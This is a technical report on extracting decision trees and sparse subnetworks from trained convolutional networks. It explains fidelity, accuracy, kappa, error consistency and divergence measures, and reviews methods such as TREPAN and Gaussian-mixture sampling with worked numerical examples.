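# Extracting decision trees and sparse subnetworks from trained convolutional networks: accuracy, fidelity and explanation

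## Convolutional networks, decision trees and what extraction means

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each category on a fixed list. Such networks classify photographs well, but a typical one contains millions of numbers set by training, and nobody can follow a prediction by reading them. One response is to extract a smaller model from the trained network. This can be a decision tree, which is a branching series of simple tests fitted to reproduce the network's answers, or a subnetwork, which is a part of the network that gives nearly the same answers with the rest removed. Researchers hope that people can read the smaller model and learn from it how the larger one works. This report calls the network to be explained the original network and the tree or subnetwork taken from it the extracted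 model.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to give a human explanations in understandable terms, and ranks logical rules, including decision trees, as the most explicit kind of explanation. It also separates methods that start from a trained network, as extraction does, from methods that change the network's design or training to make it easier to interpret.

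### How a convolutional network classifies an image

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small blocks of weights, to this grid. The Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) give the example of a filter 5 pixels high and 5 wide that spans all three colours and slides over an image of 32 by 32 pixels. At each position, the layer multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 numbers beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant. The results, called activations, form a 28 by 28 grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Six filters give six feature maps, and each map is one channel of the layer's output. A filter in the next layer spans all six channels, so it responds to combinations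 of the earlier patterns.

After each convolution, the network applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Pooling layers then shrink the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 window.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks. The 16-layer version, for example, passes an image of 224 by 224 pixels through 13 convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters. The number of channels rises from 64 to 512, while five pooling steps shrink each feature map to 7 by 7. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. The first two have 4,096 units each, and the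 last has 1,000, one per category. Roughly 103 million of the network's approximately 138 million weights connect the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer.

Filters in the first layer tend to respond to oriented edges and contrasting colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters, as Li and colleagues show. A deep channel often does not stand for one nameable thing. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe filters in high layers that respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. This makes any extracted model whose parts are channels harder to interpret, since a list of the channels that mattered is unclear if the channels themselves are.

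The last layer's outputs are the class scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: if S_c is the score of class c, then

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network's answer is the class with the highest score, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which that answer is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label is anywhere among the five highest-scoring classes. The two can differ a good deal. One network that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained on the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet contest had a top-1 accuracy of 60.3% and a top-5 accuracy of 82.3%.

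That contest drove the field for most of a decade. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017 (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Li and colleagues say convolutional networks dominated vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, have taken over since 2021, so much recent testing of explanations concerns them.

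One more tool recurs in nearly every extraction method: the gradient of a class score. The score is a complicated function of the image, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it. Simonyan and colleagues write this as

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I evaluated at I₀.

Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes, so a small change moves the score most at pixels with large entries. The same calculation gives the rate at which the score changes with an activation inside the network. The gradient describes only small changes around one image, so it can mislead about a large change such as deleting a whole channel.

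### Decision trees and why short ones are thought readable

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests. Each decision node holds one test, such as whether an animal has feathers, and the result determines which branch to follow. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds a prediction. For example, a tree that tests for feathers and then, if there are none, for fins can sort animals into birds, fish and others. The path from the root to a leaf amounts to a rule, such as "if an animal has fins but no feathers, it is a fish".

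Depth, the number of tests on the longest path, is the usual measure of a tree's size. It limits the length of any single explanation, because explaining one input's label only requires following one path. But a whole tree of depth d with two branches per node can have up to 2^d − 1 decision nodes. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) cites this growth in explaining why its trees stop at depth six, which allows at most 63 tests and 64 leaves. If each leaf names one class, a tree needs a depth of at least ten to cover ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some researchers prefer average path length to maximum depth, as in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), because a tree may handle most inputs in a few tests and need long paths only for rare cases.

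Decision trees have long been considered interpretable. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) traces this reputation at least as far back as the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". The usual reason is what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls simulatability, meaning that a person can work through every step from input to prediction in reasonable time. Lipton did not think trees were inherently simulatable, and argued that a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Zhang and colleagues disagree, at least about what "interpretable" means. They count a deep tree as interpretable in the way the Linux source code is, because a person can understand its parts even though the whole is overwhelming. For extraction, the narrower standard seems the useful one, because a tree with as many nodes as the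 original network has channels would save its reader very little work.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, tested how well people understand such trees by giving 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. People took longer and found the questions harder when the trees had more leaves, but the number of leaves had only a limited effect on whether they answered correctly. How deep a reader had to go in the tree to find the answer mattered most, while the tree's overall depth mattered little in itself. The trees were small, covered a familiar subject and used tests in plain words, so the survey supports using short trees of that kind but provides little evidence about trees extracted from image classifiers.

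What a tree's nodes test matters as much as how many tests there are. A tree whose nodes compare the red value of one pixel with a threshold is easy to execute but explains nothing that a person would recognise. Lipton points out that the individual parts of a model can be intelligible only if its inputs are. Trees for images therefore need to test features that are more meaningful to people than pixels, and finding such features is a recurring difficulty.

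### Distillation, masks and ablation

Distillation means training one model on the output probabilities of another. Suppose the original network gives a photograph a probability of 0.70 for "cat", 0.25 for "lynx" and 0.05 for everything else. The new model gets more information from these probabilities than from the true label, "cat", because they also show that the network places the picture close to lynxes. Researchers use distillation to train soft trees, among other models. A soft tree sends each input down several branches at once with different weights.

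A mask is a list of numbers, one for each channel, unit or connection, that marks which to keep and which to remove. Ablation is the removal, done by holding an activation at a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many images.

A result about a subnetwork depends partly on the values that replace the removed channels. For example, suppose a layer has four channels with activations 5, 1, 3 and 2 on some photograph, and a class score is the sum of the first three minus the fourth, which makes 7. The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) keeps the first and third channels, so the kept share, the fraction of the layer that remains, is one half. If ablation sets the other two channels to zero, the score becomes 5 + 3 = 8. If it sets them to their averages, say 2 and 1, the score becomes 5 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 9.

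A real network has too many possible masks to try them all, but gradients can help choose one. Multiplying an activation by the gradient of the score with respect to it roughly estimates how far the score would fall if that activation were set to zero. Many methods rank channels or connections by some version of this product and keep the highest-ranked ones.

### Imitating a network and selecting part of it

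A surrogate tree is a new model that need not share any weights with the original network. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its outputs, and fits a tree to the input-output pairs. The idea dates back at least to 1996, when Craven and Shavlik trained trees to mimic the predictions of a fixed, already trained network. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) applied it to networks that play video games. They ran each trained network for 1,000 episodes and recorded every game state with the action the network chose. They then reduced each screen image to 16 numbers with a convolutional feature extractor and fitted trees to the result. A reader can understand a tree's test on one of these numbers only as well as they understand the number itself. The paper calls this method distillation, although the trees learn from chosen actions and not from probabilities.

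A network that was not trained to be simple may have a decision boundary that no small tree can approximate well. According to *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), forcing a simple form on such a network after training over-simplifies its logic.

A subnetwork, by contrast, is a piece of the original network. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, state the task precisely, for the case where the thing to preserve is one channel inside the network and not the final answer. Let f(θ; x) be the channel's activation on image x in a network with weights θ. The task is to find new weights θ̄ that minimise

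Σᵢ |f(θ; xᵢ) − f(θ̄; xᵢ)|

over a set of images, on two conditions: at most κ of the new weights may differ from zero, and each must equal either the original weight or zero. The second condition is what makes this selection. The method may drop a connection but may not adjust one, so whatever the subnetwork can do was already available in the original weights.

Extracted subnetworks can be very small. For one channel in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, Hamblin and colleagues kept only 13 of 12,864 kernels, the two-dimensional slices of filters that link one channel to another. Those 13, about 0.1% of the total, are few enough to draw on one page, and the channel's activations across 2,000 images still correlated highly with the originals. Other channels in the same networks degraded quickly as kernels were removed, so this example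 does not show how small a subnetwork can typically be.

Extraction that selects real parts of the network keeps their original weights, but removing the neighbouring parts may change the activations that flow through them, as in the four-channel example above.

Some extracted models do not fit clearly into either category. Zhang and Zhu describe a tree built from a network's filters. The network makes the prediction, and the tree only shows which filters contributed and by how much.

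Extracting a subnetwork also resembles pruning, which deletes weights so that a network runs faster or fits on a smaller device, and it uses pruning's methods. An engineer who prunes for speed cares about how well the final network performs, and usually alternates between deleting weights and retraining the rest. Retraining lets the remaining weights take over the work of the deleted ones, so a pruned network that keeps its accuracy shows that a small network can do the task, but not that the original did it with those parts alone. Hamblin and colleagues therefore rule out retraining for extraction. Pruning for speed typically removes entire filters, because that makes the network faster on ordinary hardware, while Hamblin and colleagues removed single kernels because kernels are the lines in the diagram they wanted to draw.

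### What a loss of accuracy could mean

It is easy to count how often an extracted model's answers are correct and how often they match the original network's (the model's fidelity), but harder to work out what we can learn from these numbers about the original network.

Zhang and Zhu report that a network trained to recognise attributes of faces gave nearly the same score for "wearing lipstick" after researchers covered the mouth or pasted in a different one. The network relied on other parts of the face, such as the eyes, whose appearance happened to correlate with lipstick in the training pictures. A surrogate tree that tested only whether the lips are coloured might agree with this network on almost every ordinary photograph and lose little or no accuracy, but it would give a wrong account of how the network reaches its answer.

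A poor score is also ambiguous. The tree may have been too shallow, or the features at its nodes too crude. A subnetwork may fail because the ablation gave it values that did not occur in training. Or the original network may distribute its computation across so many parts that no small model can match it, which would be a finding about the network. So what can we learn about the original network from an extracted model's accuracy?

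## Accuracy and fidelity, and how each is measured

Accuracy measures how often an extracted model predicts the true label, and so how well it performs the original network's task. It is a much weaker measure of how closely the model copies the network, because two classifiers can be equally accurate but correct on different images.

Suppose a test set contains n images. For image i, let yᵢ be the true label, f(xᵢ) the original network's answer and g(xᵢ) the extracted model's answer. Then

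a = the share of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ (the original network's accuracy)

s = the share of images with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ (the extracted model's accuracy)

accuracy cost = a − s

fidelity F = the share of images with f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)

fidelity loss = 1 − F.

Fidelity does not depend on the true labels, so a researcher can measure it on unlabelled images. When the extracted model copies the network's mistakes, its fidelity rises and its accuracy falls.

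Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, defined fidelity this way for surrogate trees, using inputs held out from training. They argued that a better approximation of a model is a better interpretation of it, even if the model itself performs poorly. On a small dataset of wines, a tree extracted from a neural network came closer to its source model's score on the true labels than a tree extracted from a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), but it was a less faithful copy. Both were measured with F1 scores, which combine the share of a class's members that a model identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The network's tree scored 0.755 on the true labels, against the network's 0.795, and 0.913 when the network's predictions served as the labels. The forest's tree scored 0.925 on the true labels,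 against the forest's 0.981, and 0.938 when the forest's predictions served as the labels.

An extracted model is faithful if it describes how the original network reaches its outputs. Comparing outputs alone cannot measure faithfulness. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which put any list into the same order by different steps. Some authors call any model with high fidelity "faithful", which blurs the distinction between matching a network's outputs and describing its process.

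A single fidelity figure is also an average, so it can hide parts of a tree that copy the network badly. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a tool for asking what-if questions about decision trees, defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the original model gives the leaf's answer to an input that reaches it. The fidelity of the whole tree is the average over leaves, weighted by how many inputs reach each one. If 2% of images reach a leaf with a fidelity of 40%, and the other leaves average 96.1%, the whole tree still has a fidelity of 95%, but its explanation of why the network classified any of those 2% as it did would be unreliable. State and colleagues require sufficient fidelity for treating conclusions about the tree as conclusions about the original model, though whether a small loss of fidelity defeats an explanation is disputed.

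### The limits that two accuracies set on fidelity

Some papers report the accuracies of both models but not how often the two agree. The accuracies still limit fidelity to a range, which can be found by dividing the images into four groups: those both models classify correctly (a share b of the total), those only the original network gets right (p), those only the extracted model gets right (q), and those both get wrong. The original network's accuracy is then a = b + p, and the extracted model's is s = b + q.

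The models disagree on every image that exactly one of them classifies correctly, and these images are a share p + q of the total. Since p − q = a − s, p + q is at least |a − s|, so fidelity is at most 1 − |a − s|.

The models must agree wherever both are right. The share of images that at least one of them gets right is a + s − b, and this cannot exceed 1, so b is at least a + s − 1. Together,

max(0, a + s − 1) ≤ F ≤ 1 − |a − s|.

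Fidelity reaches its upper limit if the less accurate model is right only on images the other also gets right, and the two give the same wrong answer on every image they both get wrong. When a + s is at least 1, fidelity reaches its lower limit if at least one model is right on every image.

When both models are very accurate, the rate at which they agree can only fall within a narrow range. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and used its output probabilities together with the true labels to train a soft tree. The network classified 99.21% of test images correctly and the tree 96.76%. They did not report how often the two models agreed, but given these accuracies the rate must lie between 95.97% and 97.55%.

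Most of the first tree's fidelity comes from the digits being easy to classify. Frosst and Hinton also trained a soft tree on the true labels alone, and it reached 94.45% accuracy. By the same arithmetic, this second tree agrees with the network on between 93.66% and 95.24% of images, although it never learned from the network.

At lower accuracies the limits are wide. If two models are each right on 70.79% of images, their fidelity can be anywhere from 41.58% to 100%. Wang, Su and colleagues report this accuracy in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, both for a VGG-16 network on ImageNet and for the subnetworks they extracted from it, one per image. The subnetworks agreed with the full network on every image, but only because the method rejects any subnetwork that changes the top answer and uses the full network instead.

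The limits also make fidelity hard to compare between models of different accuracy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. The middle model would therefore have higher fidelity to the strongest, even though neither was trained to copy it.

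### Two extracted models with the same accuracy

Suppose the original network is right on 900 of 1,000 images, and two extracted models, A and B, are each right on 880. Both have an accuracy cost of 2 percentage points, and the limits allow a fidelity anywhere from 78% to 98%. Model A disagrees with the original on 30 images and model B on 180. These counts would produce that result:

| Images | Model A | Model B |
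|---|---|---|
| Both right | 876 | 810 |
| Only the original network right | 24 | 90 |
| Only the extracted model right | 4 | 70 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 94 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 20 |
| Total agreement | 970 | 820 |

Model A has a fidelity of 97% and model B of 82%. The difference is largest on the 100 images that the original network gets wrong. Model A repeats 94 of those mistakes and model B only 10, so B would be nearly useless for finding out why the network fails. B's accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the 90 images on which it loses a correct answer are nearly offset by the 70 on which it corrects the network's mistake.

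*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposes a related count for compressed language models, the number of "flips", or answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Model A has 28 flips and model B has 160. These totals are slightly lower than the number of disagreements because flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Such changes matter for extraction because a tree that labels a wolf a fox when the network labels it a husky has not reproduced the network's decision.

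### Agreement by chance

An extracted model can agree with the network on many images without having copied anything from it. Suppose a network assigns the label "heron" to 5 images in 1,000, and an extracted model for that class never uses the label. The two agree on 995 images, so fidelity is 99.5%, although the extracted model has learned nothing about how the network identifies herons.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's judgements, corrects for this. Let u_k be the share of images to which the original network gives class k, and v_k the share to which the extracted model gives it. If the two models used the classes at these rates but independently of each other, they would agree on a share

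e = Σ_k u_k v_k

of the images. Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (F − e) / (1 − e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for less. In the heron example, e = 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 0 = 0.995, which equals the fidelity, so kappa is 0. A model that finds four of the five herons and wrongly labels one other image a heron has a fidelity of 99.8%, hardly higher than before, but a kappa of about 0.80. The correction matters most for models that cover one rare class, and researchers have compared circuits, which are subnetworks extracted for such a class, at equal kappa. When both models predict each of 1,000 classes equally often, e is only 0.001 and kappa is almost the same as fidelity.

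Kappa accounts for how often each model predicts each class, but not for how often each model is right. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), a comparison of language models, gives an example in which two models each answer five of six questions correctly. Their observed agreement is 5/6 and their chance agreement is 15/36, so kappa is 0.71, a high value that mainly reflects their accuracy.

Geirhos and colleagues dealt with this by applying kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, and not to the answers themselves. They call the result error consistency. The observed overlap is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with accuracies a and s would have an overlap of

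as + (1 − a)(1 − s),

and the same kappa formula then applies. For the models in the table, the expected overlap is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804. Model A's observed overlap is 0.972, which gives an error consistency of 0.86. Model B's is 0.840, which gives 0.18. Model B's fidelity of 82% is thus only a little above what an unrelated classifier of the same accuracy would achieve.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model is. They propose a measure that uses the full probabilities. If the two models give class k the probabilities p_k and q_k, the observed agreement on one input is Σ_k p_k q_k, the chance that answers drawn at random from the two distributions would match. They average this over inputs and subtract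 the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. The measure also works without probabilities, by giving each model's chosen answer a probability of 1. For models A and B, it equals 0.85 and 0.13, assuming ten classes and chance errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones.

Two networks trained separately on the same images tend to misclassify the same images, so even high error consistency does not prove that one model was copied from another. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen convolutional networks and people on altered images, such as silhouettes and line drawings, and found that the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were.

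A more direct remedy is to compare the surrogate with a control. Stanton and colleagues used distillation to train one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. They then trained a second student in the same way from an independent teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. These control students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. A researcher could test a surrogate tree in the same way, by fitting a second tree to a separately trained network and checking whether it matches the original network less well than the first tree does. If it does not, the first tree shows something about the task or the training data, but little that is specific to the original network.

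Stanton and colleagues also provide a reference point for how much fidelity to expect. They distilled a 20-layer network into a student of the same design, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by acquiring the same weights, yet the two agreed on only about 77% of test images. Much of the gap arose because training failed to find weights that would match the teacher. Agreement on the training images was 79% after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000, but it reached nearly 100% when the student started from weights partway between random ones and the teacher's. A soft tree with 77% fidelity may therefore fall short because its training stopped at a poor solution, rather than because the network's decisions are too complex for any tree.

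### Comparing scores instead of answers

Fidelity as defined above compares only the top answers, so it ignores the probabilities behind them and the ranking of the other answers. In a two-class example from Goel and colleagues, one model gives probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49. Their top answers differ, although their probabilities are almost identical. In a second example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 lead to the same top answer as 0.51 and 0.49, although one model is nearly certain and the other is close to guessing. The subnetworks of Wang and colleagues kept every top answer, but their top-5 accuracy fell from 89.99% to 88.54%, so the ranking below the top answer had changed.

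The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares whole distributions. If the original network gives class k the probability p_k and the extracted model gives it q_k, then

KL = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k),

averaged over images. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. In Goel and colleagues' examples, using natural logarithms, it is 0.0008 for the pair with different answers and 0.62 for the pair with the same answer, the reverse of the verdict from top answers. It is also sensitive to the less likely classes, so it can reveal a tree that picks "cat" as the network does but has lost the network's second choice of "lynx". One drawback for decision trees is that KL is infinite if the extracted model gives zero probability to a class that the network considers possible, as a tree with a single class at each leaf does.

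Total variation avoids this problem. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|, and always lies between 0 and 1. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared both measures with fidelity loss for 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The share of top answers that changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL was harder to interpret. Felicio also compared pairs of compression methods that were tested on different models and texts and whose rates of changed answers differed by at least 10%. The method that changed more answers had the lower KL in 11% of these pairs and the lower total variation in 1%.

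The reason is partly that small changes to a model's scores shift the gap between its top two answers in proportion to their size, while KL grows with the square. The number of changed answers therefore grows with the square root of KL, but reports give the average KL, not the average of its square root. If each of 100 inputs has a KL of 0.01, the average KL is 0.01 and the average square root is 0.1. If one input has a KL of 1 and the rest have none, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average square root is also 0.01. The same reported KL can mean many changed answers or few. Felicio's ratio applies to slightly altered copies of a model, and it dropped below one on computer code for two models. A surrogate tree, which shares no weights with the network, may well depart from it further.

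Other measures compare individual scores. *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) builds trees to explain networks that each recognise one category, such as an animal. It reports a normalised error, which is the average absolute difference between the tree's score and the network's, divided by the range of the network's scores. This error shows how closely the tree reproduces the strength of the network's response, not only which side of a threshold the response falls on.

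Their results also show that an average depends heavily on which images it covers. For a VGG-16 network on a set of animal pictures, the normalised error fell from 0.052 near the top of the tree to 0.00 at the leaves. Accuracy also fell, from 94.4% near the top to 87.8% at the leaves, almost nine percentage points below the network's 96.7%. Zhang and colleagues computed the error only on pictures that contain the category, and each leaf holds the network's own linear formula for one such picture, so zero error does not make the leaves perfect copies of the network. The accuracy figures also include pictures without the category, which the method ignores when it builds the tree.

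Fidelity also depends on how hard the selected classes are to tell apart. AtomEx, which builds trees on a network's internal features, has lower fidelity on classes that resemble each other.

### A close copy can be a poor predictor

For a model that outputs a number and not a class, the usual measure is R squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. If f is the original network and g the extracted model, then

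R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x)).

A value of 1 means g copies the network perfectly, and 0 means g does no better than always giving the network's average output. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) calls this value the linearity score when g is the linear function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) that best approximates the network.

Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs. The surrogate matched the network's outputs well, with an R squared of 0.92. On the true costs, its R squared was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. Someone who needed a simple model for predicting costs would therefore have done better to train it directly on the data.

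The surrogate dropped the network's nonlinear part, which accounted for a small share of the variation in the network's outputs but gave it its advantage over the linear model. This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the other linear model. On the same data, the best linear copy of a network and the best linear fit to the true values are identical unless the network's errors contain a linear pattern. The shortfall from 0.78 to 0.67 therefore suggests that this network's errors contained such a pattern, or that the fitting and test data differed, and it may not recur elsewhere. These were also very small regression networks, with one or two hidden layers of at most 128 units, and none processed images.

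In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linear surrogate's R squared against the network's predictions was about 0.65 in that range and among the top 10% of incomes, but only 0.29 among the bottom 10%. The network predicted prices better than the surrogate in the middle range but worse at the top. So fidelity can change when the inputs change, and even where it stays the same, the less accurate model can become the more accurate one.

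Image classifiers can show the same tension. In one experiment, Stanton and colleagues trained a student of the same design as its teacher. The student was at first more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only if the two disagree on some images. When the researchers added artificial photographs to the training set, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with its teacher.

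### What compressed networks forget

Research on pruning provided clear early evidence that equal accuracy can hide systematic differences. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues reported that pruned image classifiers with nearly the same top-1 accuracy as the originals did much worse on particular images, and lost more accuracy on some classes than on others. The affected images were often atypical or noisy, and were also harder for people to classify. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of image, which have little effect on the average over the whole test set.

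In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues then examined who appears in such images. They found that compression amplified existing bias on the affected examples, and that pruned networks lost the most performance on underrepresented features.

Later work found that the damage can be avoided. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained networks to recognise 40 attributes, such as smiling or wavy hair, in photographs of celebrities. Their main measure was bias amplification, the degree to which a network exaggerates a correlation in the data. For example, if women make up 80% of the people with wavy hair in the test set but 85% of those the network labels as having wavy hair, the amplification is 0.05. Networks pruned to between 5% and 10% of their weights showed no significant increase in bias. Hooker and colleagues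 had seen accuracy fall even in networks pruned to 10% of their weights. Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better results to longer training and to ranking weights across the whole network instead of layer by layer.

When fewer than 5% of the weights were kept, bias increased for some attributes, although accuracy did not fall. The full network predicted 90.4% of the labels correctly, and a network with only 0.5% of its weights predicted 91.1% correctly. As bias increased, predictions also became less certain, which would be visible when comparing the networks' probabilities but not their accuracies. Iofinova and colleagues could also use the original network alone to identify the images most at risk.

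These networks continued to train while they were being pruned, so they are not extracted subnetworks. But accuracy is also an average over images for any extracted model, so a model that loses almost no accuracy may still differ from the original network on the unusual images that someone would most want explained.

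## Decision trees trained to imitate a network's outputs

A tree fitted only to a network's inputs and outputs requires no access to the network's weights or activations, so the same procedure works for any network. Ordinary decision trees run short of training examples because every test divides them into smaller groups. After eight even splits, only about 1 example in 256 remains to guide the choice of the next test. When copying a network, a researcher can avoid this shortage by generating more inputs for that part of the tree and using the network to label them.

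### TREPAN

In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built an algorithm called TREPAN on this idea. TREPAN first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's answers. The tree starts as a single leaf and grows one test at a time. At each step, TREPAN expands the leaf with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

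where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and has a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02. One that receives 10% of inputs and has a fidelity of 70% scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.

TREPAN needs a minimum number of labelled inputs at a leaf to choose a test there, which Craven and Shavlik set at 1,000. If too few training examples reach the leaf, TREPAN generates new inputs and the network labels them. The tests on the path from the root limit the values each feature can take, and TREPAN draws each value at random within those limits, roughly matching the feature's frequencies in the training data. Because it draws each feature separately, it ignores correlations between features. From a table of medical records, it might produce a patient who is two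 metres tall and weighs 40 kilograms, and the tree would then learn partly from the network's answers about unrealistic patients.

To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the single-feature test that best separates the classes. It then tries to extend this into an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions. Each step adds a condition and either leaves m unchanged or raises it by one. An example of an m-of-n test is "at least 2 of fever, cough and no rash", which an ordinary tree would need several nodes to express.

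A leaf is not split if nearly all the inputs that reach it belong to one class. With Craven and Shavlik's settings, the probability that the largest class makes up less than 95% of these inputs must be below 5%. Growth also stops once the tree has 15 internal nodes, as many as a complete tree of depth four.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four non-image tasks, each with between 13 and 64 input features. The networks had a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. For comparison, they trained trees on the true labels with C4.5, a standard algorithm.

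| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and smaller. On protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 internal nodes against 155.

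A tree can be nearly as accurate as a network without imitating it closely, as the promoter task shows. The tree was only 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the network, but the two disagreed on 14.3% of cases. In a two-class task, classifiers with the same accuracies but independent errors would agree on about 80.5% of cases, not far below the tree's 85.7%. The tree's error consistency with the network is therefore only 0.27, compared with 0.79 for heart disease. Craven and Shavlik describe their trees as close approximations of the networks, which seems fair for heart disease and voting but not for promoters.

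### Sampling from a fitted distribution

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a longer account of the method behind the wine results above, uses a different source of new inputs, a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training data. The mixture is a set of bell-shaped clusters, each with its own centre and spread along each feature. To generate an input, the algorithm picks a cluster at random, according to the clusters' weights, and draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve. Features are independent within a cluster, but the mixture can still capture correlations between them. If tall and short patients fall into different clusters, for example, each group gets its own typical body weight.

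The method also generates inputs directly inside the node that needs them. Each test compares one feature with a threshold, so the tests on a path confine every feature i to an interval from sᵢ to tᵢ. Let cluster j have weight φⱼ, centre μⱼᵢ and spread σⱼᵢ, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. Inside the node, the cluster's new weight is proportional to

φⱼ Πᵢ [Φ((tᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ) − Φ((sᵢ − μⱼᵢ)/σⱼᵢ)],

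that is, its old weight times the probability that one of its inputs reaches the node. The algorithm picks a cluster by these new weights and draws from its bell curves, cut off at the ends of the intervals, so every input it generates reaches the node. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards whatever misses the node. Deep in a tree, it discards nearly everything.

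Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree the same step-by-step procedure would build from unlimited data. This guarantees that sampling error will vanish, but not that the tree will match the network, since even the ideal tree of that size may imitate the network poorly.

For tasks with several classes, they measure agreement by fidelity in the ordinary sense. For tasks with two classes, they use the F1 score, treating the model's predictions as the labels. The two measures can differ widely when one class is rare. In the heron example above, the model that finds four of the five herons has a fidelity of 99.8% but an F1 score of 0.80.

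For neural networks, the gains over CART, another standard tree algorithm, were modest. CART, fitted only to a network's outputs on the original training inputs, scored 0.949 on breast cancer data, 0.964 on skin disease and 0.820 on prostate cancer. Bastani and colleagues' method, which added generated inputs, scored 0.956, 0.997 and 0.842.

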